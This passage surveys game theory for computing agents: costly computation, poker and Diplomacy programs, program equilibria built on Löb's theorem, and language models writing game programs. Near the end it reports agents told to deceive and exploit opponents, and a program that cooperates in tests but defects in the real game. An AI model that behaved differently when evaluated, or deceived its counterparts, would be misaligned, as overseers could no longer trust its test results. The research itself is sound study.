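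One of their examples has a single player. You see a large odd number and can either say whether it is prime or decline to answer. You get 2 dollars if you are right, lose 1,000 if you are wrong, and get 1 dollar if you decline. If computing is free, you should always work out the answer. If the number is long enough, the computation costs more than the extra dollar, and you should decline.

With costs like these, a finite game may have no Nash equilibrium. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors a machine that randomises costs 2 and one that always makes the same move costs 1. If your machine randomises, you could switch to one that always plays whichever single move does best against my machine. It would earn at least as much in the game and cost less, so neither of us randomises in equilibrium. But if we both play fixed moves, at least one of us would gain by switching to another move. Nash's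 theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that players can randomise at no cost. Halpern and Pass proved that if randomising adds no cost and the players choose from a finite set of deterministic machines, an equilibrium exists under mild conditions on the game, even if the machines have different costs.

Their model also gives a reason to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known number of rounds. By the usual argument, both players should defect in the last round, since the other player will have no later round in which to punish them. Knowing that, they should defect in the second-to-last round too, and so on back to the first. In experiments, people often cooperate anyway. A common pattern is tit for tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

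Halpern and Pass use a harsher dilemma than the one above. Each player gains 3 if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect, while a lone defector gains 5 and the other player loses 5. The best reply to tit for tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains an extra 2. But a machine that does this has to count the rounds, whereas tit for tat needs no memory because each player sees the other's last move. If a payoff in round m is multiplied by δ^m, with δ between 0.5 and 1, the extra 2 in the last round, N, is worth 2δ^N. If the deduction for using memory is at least that large and there are more than two rounds, it is an equilibrium for both players to use tit for tat. With δ = 0.9, a deduction of 0.25 is enough for 20 rounds, and about 0.01 is enough for 50.

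A machine without memory could still defect at random and might hit the last round, but it would be at least as likely to defect too early and do worse as a result. Halpern and Pass suggest testing their explanation by showing people a counter with the number of rounds left. If people then defect more towards the end, keeping count was probably a burden.

Halpern and Pass acknowledge two weaknesses in the model. Almost any behaviour can be made an equilibrium by choosing how much each machine reduces its user's payoff, so an explanation is only as good as the independent evidence for these penalties. The model also assumes that players know every machine's penalty and can work out which machine is best without any penalty for doing so. Nor does the model settle which equilibrium the players will reach. Always defecting needs no memory either, so two players who always defect are also in equilibrium,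 and each needs some reason to expect tit for tat from the other. We can use the model to find which procedures are worth their penalties for a player who already knows which procedures the others use.

### Winning without a guarantee

In 2019, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built Pluribus, a program that plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, without trying to prove that it would play an equilibrium. Pluribus learned by playing against copies of itself, using a method based on regret matching that keeps a separate regret for each decision in a hand. This method is guaranteed to approach a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but not in six-player poker. Brown and Sandholm also doubted that equilibrium was the right target, because six players who each compute an equilibrium may compute different ones.

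During a hand, Pluribus searches a few moves ahead. After that point, it lets each opponent choose among four strategies rather than assuming they will stick to one. The four are its own precomputed strategy and versions of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising. A plan that works against only one of these therefore scores lower than a plan that works against all four.

One copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands against professionals, five at a time. It won about five big blinds per hundred hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). The standard error was about half that, so the result is good but not overwhelming evidence that Pluribus was better than these players. The main computation took eight days on one 64-core server, and Brown and Sandholm put its cost at about $144.

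Self-play did less well in Diplomacy, a board game for seven players who need allies. In 2021, Anton Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program without any human games. In a two-player version, it played better than people. In the full game, it learned a way of playing that was incompatible with that of programs trained on human games, and the researchers took this as evidence that Diplomacy has several equilibria. In 2022, they used a procedure that looks for strong moves but stays close to how people play. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two programs trained this way had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games.

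A poker program could win without a shared custom, but a Diplomacy program had to play the equilibrium, or the rough approximation to one, that people were already playing. A complete list of either game's equilibria wouldn't have shown which one the players were near. Brown and Sandholm also couldn't have used such a list to find out whether eight days on one server would be enough, or how much their program would win from professionals who weren't playing any equilibrium on the list.

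## What changes when players can read each other's programs?

The professionals who played against Pluribus could learn how it chose its moves only by watching it play. In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other programs' source code and then chooses a move. Each combination of moves has the same payoffs as in the original game. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, so no player can gain by changing only their own program.

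In most of the games discussed so far, Row's procedure determined only Row's move. Column might have had beliefs about her procedure, but secretly replacing it would not have changed his move. In a program game, Row's program is part of the input to Column's, so replacing it can change what he does. Suppose Column's program in Chicken predicts Row's move and makes the best reply. If Row submits "always dare", Column's program swerves and Row gets 7, like Schwarz's mad driver.

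The definition of equilibrium still keeps Column's strategy fixed while Row considers a change. But Column's strategy is now a program, which can make different moves against different opponents. Causal decision theorists, who defect in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, may therefore have a reason to submit programs that cooperate.

The model also fits some human organisations. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, give the example of a company that reads another's bylaws before dealing with it.

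### A program that cooperates with its copies

The simplest cooperative program compares the other program's code with its own, cooperates if the two match exactly, and defects otherwise. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described such a program in the 1980s, and Moshe Tennenholtz used the idea in 2004 when he introduced program equilibrium. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls the program CliqueBot. CliqueBot can contain its own code without being infinitely long by storing a template with a gap and filling the gap with the template when it runs.

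Two CliqueBots cooperate and, with the payoffs used earlier, get 3 each. If Row submits any other program, Column's CliqueBot defects. Row then gets 1 if her program defects and 0 if it cooperates, so she does worse either way. The same is true for Column, so two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium.

The program game has a new, good equilibrium, but two programs that always defect still form a bad one, because no program can get more than 1 against an opponent that always defects.

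Ken Binmore suggested in the 1980s that players modelled as computing machines might exchange their code before a game. According to Barasz and colleagues, he still considered it irrational to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. He also thought a rational player should be able to take advantage of an opponent's mistakes. CliqueBot does this to some extent, since it gets a payoff of 5 by defecting against a program that always cooperates.

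### Which payoffs can programs secure?

Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) states that a list of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium exactly when it meets two conditions. The players must be able to produce these payoffs by choosing strategies independently, and each player must get at least her minimax payoff, the lowest to which the others can limit her. In this theorem, players can choose only programs that always finish running.

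The programs used in the proof work like CliqueBot. Each player's program plays its part if the other programs have the expected code. If one player's program doesn't, the others play whatever holds that player's payoff down. In a two-player game, nobody can get less than the minimax payoff in equilibrium, because a player could always submit a program that ignores the other's code and plays the strategy that guarantees her that payoff.

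In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the minimax payoff is 1, so Row's program could always cooperate with Column's while Column's cooperates only half the time. Row would average 1.5 and Column 4. This unequal arrangement is also an equilibrium, because if either player submitted a different program, the other's program would defect and the deviator would get at most 1.

In Chicken, two programs can both swerve and get 6 each if each is written to dare against any program it doesn't recognise. A driver who submitted a different program would get at most 2. In the division of ten dollars, a program might demand two dollars when it faces a copy of itself and all ten otherwise. Two such programs leave six dollars unclaimed, but neither player can gain by submitting a different program, because the other player's program would then demand all ten.

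This resembles the folk theorem for repeated games, but the players don't need patience because the punishment comes in the same round as the departure. As in repeated games, they have difficulty choosing among the equilibria. The original game of dividing ten dollars already had an equilibrium for every way of dividing the money, and the program game adds many that waste some of it.

CliqueBot makes this difficulty worse. If Row adds a comment (a note that the computer ignores) to her CliqueBot and Column doesn't add the same one, the programs no longer match. Both defect and get 1 each, though either player could have had 3 by copying the other's text exactly. Barasz and colleagues point out that one could give the program a list of other programs to cooperate with. But someone would have to write this list in advance, and it would omit any suitable program its author hadn't thought of.

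### Cooperation by proof

A better program would respond to what the other program does instead of how it is written. If two such programs ran each other to find out, neither would finish. *FairBot*, which Barasz and colleagues describe, instead looks for a proof that the other program cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Numbers can represent programs and proofs, so arithmetic can express claims such as "this program cooperates with that one" and "there is a proof of this sentence".

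Two FairBots cooperate with each other, because each finds a proof that the other will cooperate. Mutual defection also seems consistent, since each would defect if it found no such proof, but Vladimir Slepnev showed that this can't happen. The argument uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955: whenever "if there is a proof of S, then S is true" is provable in arithmetic, S itself is provable.

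With two FairBots, Alice's and Bob's, the argument goes as follows:

1. If there is a proof that Alice's program cooperates, Bob's program will find it and cooperate. If there is a proof that Bob's cooperates, Alice's will find it and cooperate. Arithmetic can prove both of these facts from the programs' code.
2. From a proof that both programs cooperate, one can get a proof that each of them does.
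3. So arithmetic can prove that if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate.
4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can prove that both cooperate.
5. Each program finds the proof about the other and cooperates.

Löb's theorem is surprising because we might expect arithmetic to prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true" for every S, including false ones. But if arithmetic could prove this when S is a contradiction, it would prove its own consistency, and Kurt Gödel had shown that no consistent system of this kind can do that.

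Critch and colleagues' outline of Löb's proof shows how the programs avoid an endless chain of reasoning about each other. Let L be the sentence "If there is a proof of L, both programs cooperate." Logicians know how to construct self-referential sentences like this. Suppose there is a proof of L. From it we can also prove that L has a proof, and combining the two gives a proof that both programs cooperate. The programs would find this proof and cooperate. So if there is a proof of L, both programs cooperate. This is L itself, so we have proved L. There is therefore a proof of L, and both programs cooperate.

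We can't use the same argument to show that two FairBots defect, because a FairBot doesn't act on a proof of defection. Players with a reflective oracle could end up at any consistent equilibrium, but here the programs' code determines whether both cooperate or both defect.

FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as arithmetic proves only true statements. Barasz and colleagues call this property being unexploitable. No opponent can get 5 against FairBot, so the most any opponent can get is the 3 that another FairBot gets. Two FairBots therefore form a program equilibrium. They also cooperate when they are written in different programming languages, and in many cases when they search for proofs in different logical systems.

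Barasz and colleagues see one fault in FairBot. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 3 when it could get 5 by defecting. They defend defecting here with the example of a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, she is in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a virus that always cooperates, and nobody thinks she should cooperate in return by spreading it.

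PrudentBot, an improvement on FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program cooperates with it and that the other program defects against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with itself, defects against a program that always cooperates, and is unexploitable.

### Rounds of proof

Abram Demski interprets FairBot as a "grim trigger" strategy, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever, except that FairBot's rounds consist of proof instead of play.

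A standard method for evaluating statements about provability makes this exact. We number the rounds from 0 and, in each round, count a statement as provable if it was true in every earlier round. For programs like FairBot and PrudentBot, the moves eventually stop changing, and these final moves are the ones the programs actually make.

In round 0 there are no earlier rounds, so every statement counts as provable and two FairBots cooperate. In every later round, each has cooperated in all earlier rounds, so both cooperate again. Against a program that always defects, FairBot cooperates in round 0 and defects from round 1 on, so its real move is to defect.

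PrudentBot's second proof has to come from a slightly stronger logical system, which adds the axiom that arithmetic is consistent. In terms of rounds, this means ignoring round 0. Even FairBot cooperates with a constant defector in that round, so a PrudentBot that counted it would defect against FairBot.

In an ordinary repeated game, every round has a payoff, so a player may lose by cooperating first, and she may want to defect in the last round if she knows when it is. In the rounds of proof, only the moves the programs settle on have payoffs, so FairBot loses nothing by cooperating with a defector in round 0. There is also no last round in which another program could defect against it.

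### Proofs of limited length

A FairBot that searched every possible proof would never finish if no proof existed. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) studies FairBots that only consider proofs up to a certain length. Two such FairBots cooperate if the limit is large enough, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for proofs of limited length. They defect if the limit is too small for any proof.

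Critch and colleagues call this program DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation". At several talks, they described two DUPOCs to around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty in total. After about five minutes of small-group discussion, around 95 per cent guessed that the programs would run out of proofs and defect. The usual reason was that each program would have to prove that the other proves that the first proves something, and so on without end. The sentence L avoids this regress by referring to itself.

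The same paper studies CUPOD, "Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection". Two CUPODs defect against each other if the limit is large, even though CUPOD seems friendlier than DUPOC because it never defects against a program that cooperates with it. The proof is the same as before with the moves exchanged, since a proof of defection now causes defection. If the limit were only ten characters, they would find no proof and would cooperate, so raising the limit enough makes both of them worse off.

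Critch and colleagues suggest that this matters to institutions that are about to become more open. Two organisations that cooperate because neither understands the other well enough to predict a betrayal may stop cooperating when they understand each other better. Critch and colleagues recommend that such organisations adopt policies more like DUPOC's before they open up, so that understanding each other leads them to cooperate.

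They could not prove what happens when DUPOC plays CUPOD, although they conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. The rounds of proof give this answer for versions with no limit:

| Round | DUPOC | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cooperates | Defects |
| 1 | Defects | Cooperates |
| 2 and later | Defects | Cooperates |

After round 0, DUPOC has seen a defection and never cooperates again, while CUPOD has seen cooperation and can no longer prove that DUPOC defects.

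For programs with a limit on proof length, Critch and colleagues considered an argument that DUPOC defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates, but they found a gap in it. The argument is that the two programs are mirror images, so they must make opposite moves, and DUPOC must be the one that defects because no one can exploit it. But swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in a program doesn't swap them inside the system that checks its proofs, so a short proof about one program might become a long proof about the other.

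Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, closed the gap by designing a proof system in which swapping the two moves turns any proof into another proof of the same length. DUPOC therefore defects against CUPOD and CUPOD cooperates, whatever their shared limit. They checked this result with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The result may not hold for other proof systems.

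No one knows how large the limit has to be in practice. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists this as an open problem and suggests starting with two specific programs in a simple proof system and finding the smallest limit at which they cooperate. The search time also depends on which proofs the programs try first. If a program tries all strings of characters in alphabetical order, its search time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. But if two DUPOCs start with the known proof that they cooperate, they can finish in a fraction of a second.

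The argument also works when programs cooperate only with some probability. Critch and colleagues describe a DUPOC that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that the other program cooperates with at least that probability. If q is at least 1/2 and the limit on proof length is large enough, the probability that two such programs both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, which is 0.9 when q is 0.95.

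### A self-fulfilling proof

Self-fulfilling proofs can also lead a program to a bad choice. Patrick LaVictoire, who worked on FairBot, explains this with an imaginary tournament. Programs play each other one-on-one in a series of games that their programmers don't know in advance. Each program can read its own code, its opponent's code, and the payoffs, but keeps no record of earlier games.

In LaVictoire's tournament, a decision theory is a program. All the programs can use the same inference module, which tries to deduce facts from code and either gives a correct answer or reports that it found none. No module can deduce what every program will do. The decision theories differ in the queries they send to the module and in how they use the answers. One program might use the module to predict its opponent's move and then make the best reply. It would play paper against an opponent that always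 plays rock, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it would defect against every opponent, including FairBot. FairBot checks only whether its opponent cooperates, and two FairBots get 3 each.

Naive decision theory, as LaVictoire calls it, seems more sensible than either. The program assumes each of its possible moves in turn and tries to deduce the payoff. It then makes the move with the highest payoff. If it can't deduce enough, it plays its part in a Nash equilibrium.

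Suppose this program has no opponent and simply gets $1 if it outputs A and $10 if it outputs B. We would expect it to prove "if I output A, I get $1" and "if I output B, I get $10", and then output B. But suppose it first looks for a proof of this sentence:

"If I output A, I get $1, and if I output B, I get $0."

If there is a proof of the sentence, the program finds it and outputs A. The first half of the sentence is true by the rules of the game. The second half is also true, because the program does not output B, and in ordinary logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. So if there is a proof of the sentence, the sentence is true. This implication is provable from the code in the program's logic, so by Löb's theorem the sentence is provable too. The program finds the proof, outputs A and gets $1.

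Everything the program proved is true, but it was wrong to use "if I output B, I get $0" to predict what would happen if it chose B. That statement is true only because the program doesn't choose B. The program would get $10 if it looked for the sensible proof first, so its choice depends on the order in which it searches. An opponent could exploit this by including code that steers the program to a misleading proof.

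Forbidding the program from proving things about its own output doesn't help. It could still prove something about its output in a form it doesn't recognise, and no program can recognise every such form.

One of Critch and colleagues' examples seems to contain the same trap. Their program DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program defects". As an easy exercise, they asked readers what it does against a program that always cooperates, and answered that both cooperate. But since the opponent never defects, the sentence is true only if DIMCID defects. DIMCID therefore defects if it can prove that it will defect, and by Löb's theorem it can prove this when its limit is large enough. Duclaux and colleagues report that the published answer is wrong.

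However, reasoning about one's own move doesn't always go wrong. A program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program cooperates" will cooperate with a copy of itself and with DUPOC. Critch and colleagues proved that the first program is also unexploitable.

### Running the other program

If the other program is a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about what it will do, but it may still be easy to run. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld found a way for programs to run each other without an endless regress of simulations. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without running the other program. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against his and copies the other program's move.

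When two of these programs meet, the first may run the second, which may run the first again, and so on. But each run cooperates immediately with probability ε, so the chain eventually ends. With ε = 0.05, it contains 19 simulations on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier one copies the action of the program it ran, so both programs always cooperate.

A constant defector gets 5 when Oesterheld's program cooperates outright and 1 when it copies the defection. Its expected payoff is

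5ε + 1 × (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε,

which is 1.2 when ε is 0.05. It gains 0.2 compared with playing another defector, but would have got 3 by cooperating. Oesterheld's program averages 0.95 against it, so the small probability of cooperating outright costs its user 0.05.

A more cunning opponent could defect only some of the time. Suppose it cooperates with probability q. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability c = ε + (1 − ε)q, and the opponent's expected payoff is

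q × 3c + (1 − q) × (1 + 4c).

If ε is at most 1/3, the opponent's expected payoff is highest when it always cooperates (q = 1), so the two programs form an equilibrium. If ε is 0.4, an opponent that always defects gets only 2.6 on average, but one that defects one time in six gets slightly more than the 3 it would get by always cooperating.

Oesterheld's program plays something like tit for tat over a chain of simulations, whereas FairBot plays grim trigger over rounds of proof. Oesterheld's program responds the same way to any two programs that behave the same way, so changing a comment in the opponent's code doesn't affect its response.

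The program is harder to extend to three players. If each program runs both of the others with probability 0.95, it starts 1.9 new simulations on average, and each of those starts 1.9 more. The process ends only about one time in nineteen.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, the program moves at once. Otherwise, it runs the programs, including itself, with numbers removed from the start of the list. The simulated programs then have lower counts, so the process must end. Each program can respond to the whole history of simulated moves, as in a repeated game. With these programs, players can reach any payoffs that they could produce by coordinating their moves, as long as each gets more than her minimax payoff.

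Without a shared list, simulation can achieve less. Cooper and colleagues imagine three pirates with thirty gold pieces. If all three cooperate, they get ten each. A pirate who defects alone gets fourteen and leaves the others with nothing, unless both others have hired lawyers, in which case all three get nine.

Suppose the first pirate's program uses its random numbers to defect three times out of four. The other two programs can each detect this by simulation, but only independently and at most three times out of four, so both hire lawyers at once at most 9/16 of the time. She then averages 10.75, more than she gets by cooperating. If the others respond by defecting instead, she still averages about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition about when the programs stop, programs that learn about each other only by simulation can't sustain full cooperation in this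 game without shared random numbers. Programs that compare code can sustain it, as Tennenholtz's theorem implies.

### Which gains come from the procedure?

Two CliqueBots get 3 each, the same as two FairBots, even though CliqueBot does almost no reasoning. They can cooperate because the enlarged game lets each player commit to a response before the other's program moves. A court-enforced contract between the players could have the same effect. Adam Kalai and colleagues proved a similar folk theorem in 2010, mainly with commitments between human institutions in mind.

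The programs' procedures matter when the players submit different programs. This table gives the payoff to the program on the left against each program along the top, assuming that limits on proof length don't affect the result.

| | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| FairBot | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
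| Always cooperate | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

CliqueBot, FairBot and PrudentBot each get 3 against their own copies, so their payoffs in these equilibria don't distinguish them. But if Row submits FairBot and Column submits PrudentBot, they still cooperate, and this is also an equilibrium, so these two programs are interchangeable in Nash's sense. If only one player switches to CliqueBot, both get 1. The enlarged game therefore makes cooperation possible, and with a good procedure, cooperation depends less on the players choosing the same program.

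This advantage is clearest in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation is the natural outcome to look for. In other games, Barasz and colleagues note, programs like FairBot turn the game into a problem of coordination or bargaining. If two programs must divide ten dollars, one might search for a proof that the other accepts an equal split, while the other searches for a proof that it can have six dollars. Neither would find a proof, even though both searched correctly, because their programmers disagreed about which outcome was fair.

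The gains from both sources also disappear if a player can change what her program does without the other program being able to detect it. Duclaux and colleagues study games in which each program receives only partial information about its opponent. A player has what they call undetectable deviations if she could replace any program she submits with one that gives the opponent's program the same information but makes any move she likes. If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria without randomising are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game, so both programs defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

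Suppose Column can't read Row's code but can see how her program behaves on a fixed set of tests. If her program can tell a test from the real game, it can cooperate in every test and defect in the real game. A proof about its behavior in the tests won't help Column, because he needs evidence about what it will do against his own program.

### Language models as players

Until recently, researchers studied program games mostly with programs they wrote themselves. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could read and write such programs. They used a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as here.

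Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested how well models could read programs. They took 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library. A model saw a strategy's code and had to predict whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The researchers removed the comments and disguised the strategies' names so that the models couldn't rely on descriptive names. In a harder version, they replaced all the names in the code with random strings.

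The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time with disguised strategy names and 84.2 per cent with random strings. Some weaker models improved when prompted to reason step by step, with Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code rising from 40.2 to 79.7 per cent. All the models were less accurate at predicting strategies that randomise.

These scores show that models can follow the logic of unfamiliar code. But even the best model misjudged about 29 of the 239 strategies, so a player who cooperated based on such predictions would sometimes be exploited. The test also leaves out the circularity that makes program games difficult, because the imagined opponent always cooperates and doesn't read anyone's code.

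To test program writing, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had pairs of agents based on the model Kimi K2 submit programs for ten games in a row. Each program received its opponent's code. Before writing a new program, an agent could also read the opponent's previous program and see how the earlier games had gone. They told some agents only to maximise their own payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to use deception where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times.

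The agents also played the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins of two colours. A player gains 1 for taking a coin of her own colour and loses 2 if the other player takes one. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player is tempted to take every coin.

The agents responded to each other's programs. Another language model judged the programs written after the first game and classified only 9.9 per cent as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. Agents told to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often, and cooperative agents mostly wrote defences. The deceptive agents took some advantage of the cooperative ones but didn't do much better than their opponents overall.

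Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which types of agent that earned more than average became more common. In the Coin Game, the agents that maximised their payoff took over. In the repeated dilemma, the population could settle on either the cooperative type or the deceptive type, depending on its initial mix, as in the Stag Hunt.

It is hard to tell how much of the cooperation came from access to the other program's code. The programs used that code most in the first game and much less in later ones. In the repeated dilemma, they grew simpler and more like tit for tat, which needs only the history of moves. The agents may also have known such strategies from their training data. People often cooperate in a repeated dilemma without reading any code, even when they know which round is the last. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call the results approximate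 program equilibria, but a population that stops changing shows only that none of the three types does better, and some other program might still do so.

A single-round dilemma would test the effect of transparency more directly, because the programs have no earlier play to respond to. In Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, Duclaux and colleagues varied how much information programs received about each other. With more information, the programs could sustain more cooperation in equilibrium. Simulated populations in which successful programs spread also ended up cooperating more.

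## Is there a best procedure whatever the other players use?

Someone who must submit one program to play many games against unknown opponents cannot choose one that does at least as well as every other program against every opponent. *How can we compare decision theories?*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, gives a short argument for this using the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Any strategy that ever cooperates with an opponent that always defects gets less than it could have, so the best strategy would have to defect in the first round. But another possible opponent is grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects. Against it, a strategy that defects in the first round loses all the gains from later cooperation.

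A program that reads its opponent's code can avoid this trap by telling the two opponents apart before it moves, but it can't avoid another trap in the division of ten dollars. Suppose one opponent always demands $9. Another, the tester, works out what your program would do against that opponent. If your program would settle for the remaining $1, the tester demands $9. Otherwise, it demands $5. A program that settles gets at most $1 from either opponent. A program that refuses gets nothing from the first opponent but can get $5 from the tester. Every program either settles or refuses, so none is best against both.

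The trap works because the game has several equilibria and the opponents steer towards different ones. Slepnev concluded that the best player depends on which other players exist. He added that this goes "all the way down", since the best theory for choosing a player also depends on the other players.

In the comments on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski replied that a single agent has no strategy that is best in every environment either. Leaving the umbrella at home is best only if it doesn't rain. Decision theory identifies the best act given the agent's uncertainty. Demski finds this fairly satisfying and thinks the usual picture of games offers nothing as good. A player who has beliefs about the programs she will meet can compare her options in the same way. But the tester's demand depends on the player's program, whereas the weather doesn't depend on the agent's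 rule for carrying umbrellas.

### Should a program settle for one dollar?

Slepnev used the division of ten dollars to criticise a program that another forum member was trying to design. The program demands five dollars from a copy of itself and makes the best reply to any fixed demand, so it demands and gets one dollar against a program that always demands nine. If Row submits this program, Column does better by submitting "always demand nine" than by submitting a copy, because he gets nine dollars instead of five. The program is not a best reply to itself, so two copies don't form a program equilibrium. Two programs that always demand five do form one, but either would get nothing against a program that always demands nine, when it could have got a dollar by demanding one.

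The designer agreed that this would matter in a tournament but doubted that it settled how to respond to a demand for nine dollars in the real world. If someone made the demand because she predicted that you would give in, a policy of refusing could have deterred her. If she would have made it anyway, refusing only loses you a dollar. He admitted that he couldn't express this argument mathematically.

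An opponent's code often doesn't show whether a stubborn person or a calculating one submitted it, because either might submit "always demand nine". The best policy for a program that sees only the code therefore depends on how common each kind of person is. Suppose a share s of opponents demand nine whatever you do, and the rest demand nine if your program would settle for a dollar, but five if it wouldn't. Settling earns you 1 dollar and refusing earns an average of 5(1 − s) dollars, so refusing is better unless at least 80 per cent of opponents are stubborn.

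Two readers of Demski's post had a similar argument about Chicken. One thought that a driver using updateless decision theory should swerve for a madman but crash into a clever opponent who had made himself mad to exploit her. He reasoned that if she was ready to crash, the opponent would have no reason to make himself mad. The other thought that a person playing against a program that could simulate her completely would keep going, because the program would predict this and swerve. To resist her, the program would have to avoid treating what it had proved about her as a fixed fact, and nobody knows how to build a program that does this in general.

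A program can also refuse some of the time. If it accepts a demand for nine with probability 0.55 and otherwise insists on five, the opponent averages 4.95, which is less than the 5 he would get by asking for half. The program averages 0.55, whereas it would get nothing by always refusing. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* examines this policy of making a fair demand and rejecting unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness. The policy solves the problem if nearly everyone adopts it, or if the other player chooses his demand in response to your policy. But you don't choose your policy in response to his, because you don't want him to exploit you, and he may reason the same way.

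### Enforcing an agreement and choosing one

These policies treat five dollars each as the fair division. Slepnev argued that enforcing an agreement and deciding which agreement is fair are separate problems, and that reading code helps only with enforcement. Programs that can read each other can enforce almost any rule that their owners accept. They could even play chess to decide who gets the money, with each program checking that the other follows the result. But they need to start with the same rule, and proofs of cooperation don't supply one.

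In support, he argued that if some utility-maximising program could play every game well against its own copy, we could find the fair outcome of any game by running two copies. People who study bargaining have looked for such a universal answer for decades without agreeing on one, so it would be surprising if a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma contained it.

Slepnev considered the problem solved in two kinds of game. One is the symmetric game, where the players could exchange places without changing anything. They can then choose the best correlated equilibrium that treats them alike, which gives each player five dollars on average in the division of ten dollars.

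The other kind has transferable utility, meaning that players can pay each other and a payment is worth as much to the recipient as to the payer. The players can then choose whatever gives the largest total and divide it according to the Shapley value, which gives each player the average of what she adds to the group over every order in which the players could join. Suppose Alice can earn 4 alone, Bob can earn 2 alone, and together they can earn 10. Alice adds 4 if she joins first and 8 if she joins second, so she gets 6. Bob adds 2 if he joins first and 6 if he joins second, so he gets 4.

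In *Freaky Fairness*, Slepnev turned this into a program. If all the other programs are copies of it, it plays for the largest total payoff and divides that total according to the Shapley value. If some players submit a different program, it and the remaining copies hold those players' combined payoff down to the most they could guarantee themselves as a group. He claimed that no player or group of players could gain by submitting a different program.

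*Freaky Unfairness* gives a counterexample with three players. Each nominates someone, and anyone with at least two nominations wins $300. Three copies of Slepnev's program share the prize, getting $100 each. A player who deviates alone gets nothing, so this is still a program equilibrium. But two players who deviate together can nominate one of themselves and take $150 each. No other division would fix this, because any two players can secure the full $300, and no division gives every pair that much. Slepnev accepted that his result applied to far fewer games than he had thought.

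Even with two players, the program works only if its opponent uses the same rule. Slepnev assumed for the sake of argument that the Shapley value is fair, but mentioned a rival rule, the nucleolus. Two programs that differed only in this choice would treat each other as enemies.

### Nash's bargaining solution

Slepnev regarded games without symmetry or transferable utility as unsolved. Another forum member suggested using Nash's theory of bargaining for them. The theory starts from a disagreement point, which is what the players get if they fail to agree. It selects the outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over that point:

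(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

Two players are dividing ten dollars, and both get nothing if they don't agree. If each player's utility equals the dollars received, the Nash bargaining solution maximises x(10 − x), where x is one player's share, so each gets five dollars.

Slepnev's first doubt was about the disagreement point, because a game with several equilibria has several candidates for it. The other member pointed out that Nash had dealt with this in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), and Slepnev conceded. In Nash's model, each player chooses a threat, which she must carry out if the two players don't agree, and their threats determine the disagreement point. A change of threat that improves the final agreement for one player makes it worse for the other. The choice of threats is therefore like a zero-sum game, and all its equilibria lead to the same payoffs.

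Under this solution, a player gains from being able to harm the other. Suppose Alice and Bob can share 10 if they agree and can pay each other freely. Bob has no threat, but Alice can do something that costs her 1 and him 5. The disagreement point is then −1 for Alice and −5 for Bob. Agreement improves on this by 16 in total, which they split equally, so Alice ends up with 7 and Bob with 3. This may describe their bargaining power accurately, but Bob could reasonably deny that it is fair.

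Slepnev also tried to derive the solution from utility maximisation by a single program and failed. With more than two players, the theory has to cover every coalition that might form, and he found many competing values with different justifications. Piero Tedeschi's paper *Bargained-Correlated Equilibria* offers another way to define the disagreement point. Slepnev found its reasoning plausible but was unsure what to make of a disagreement point that the players can't reach.

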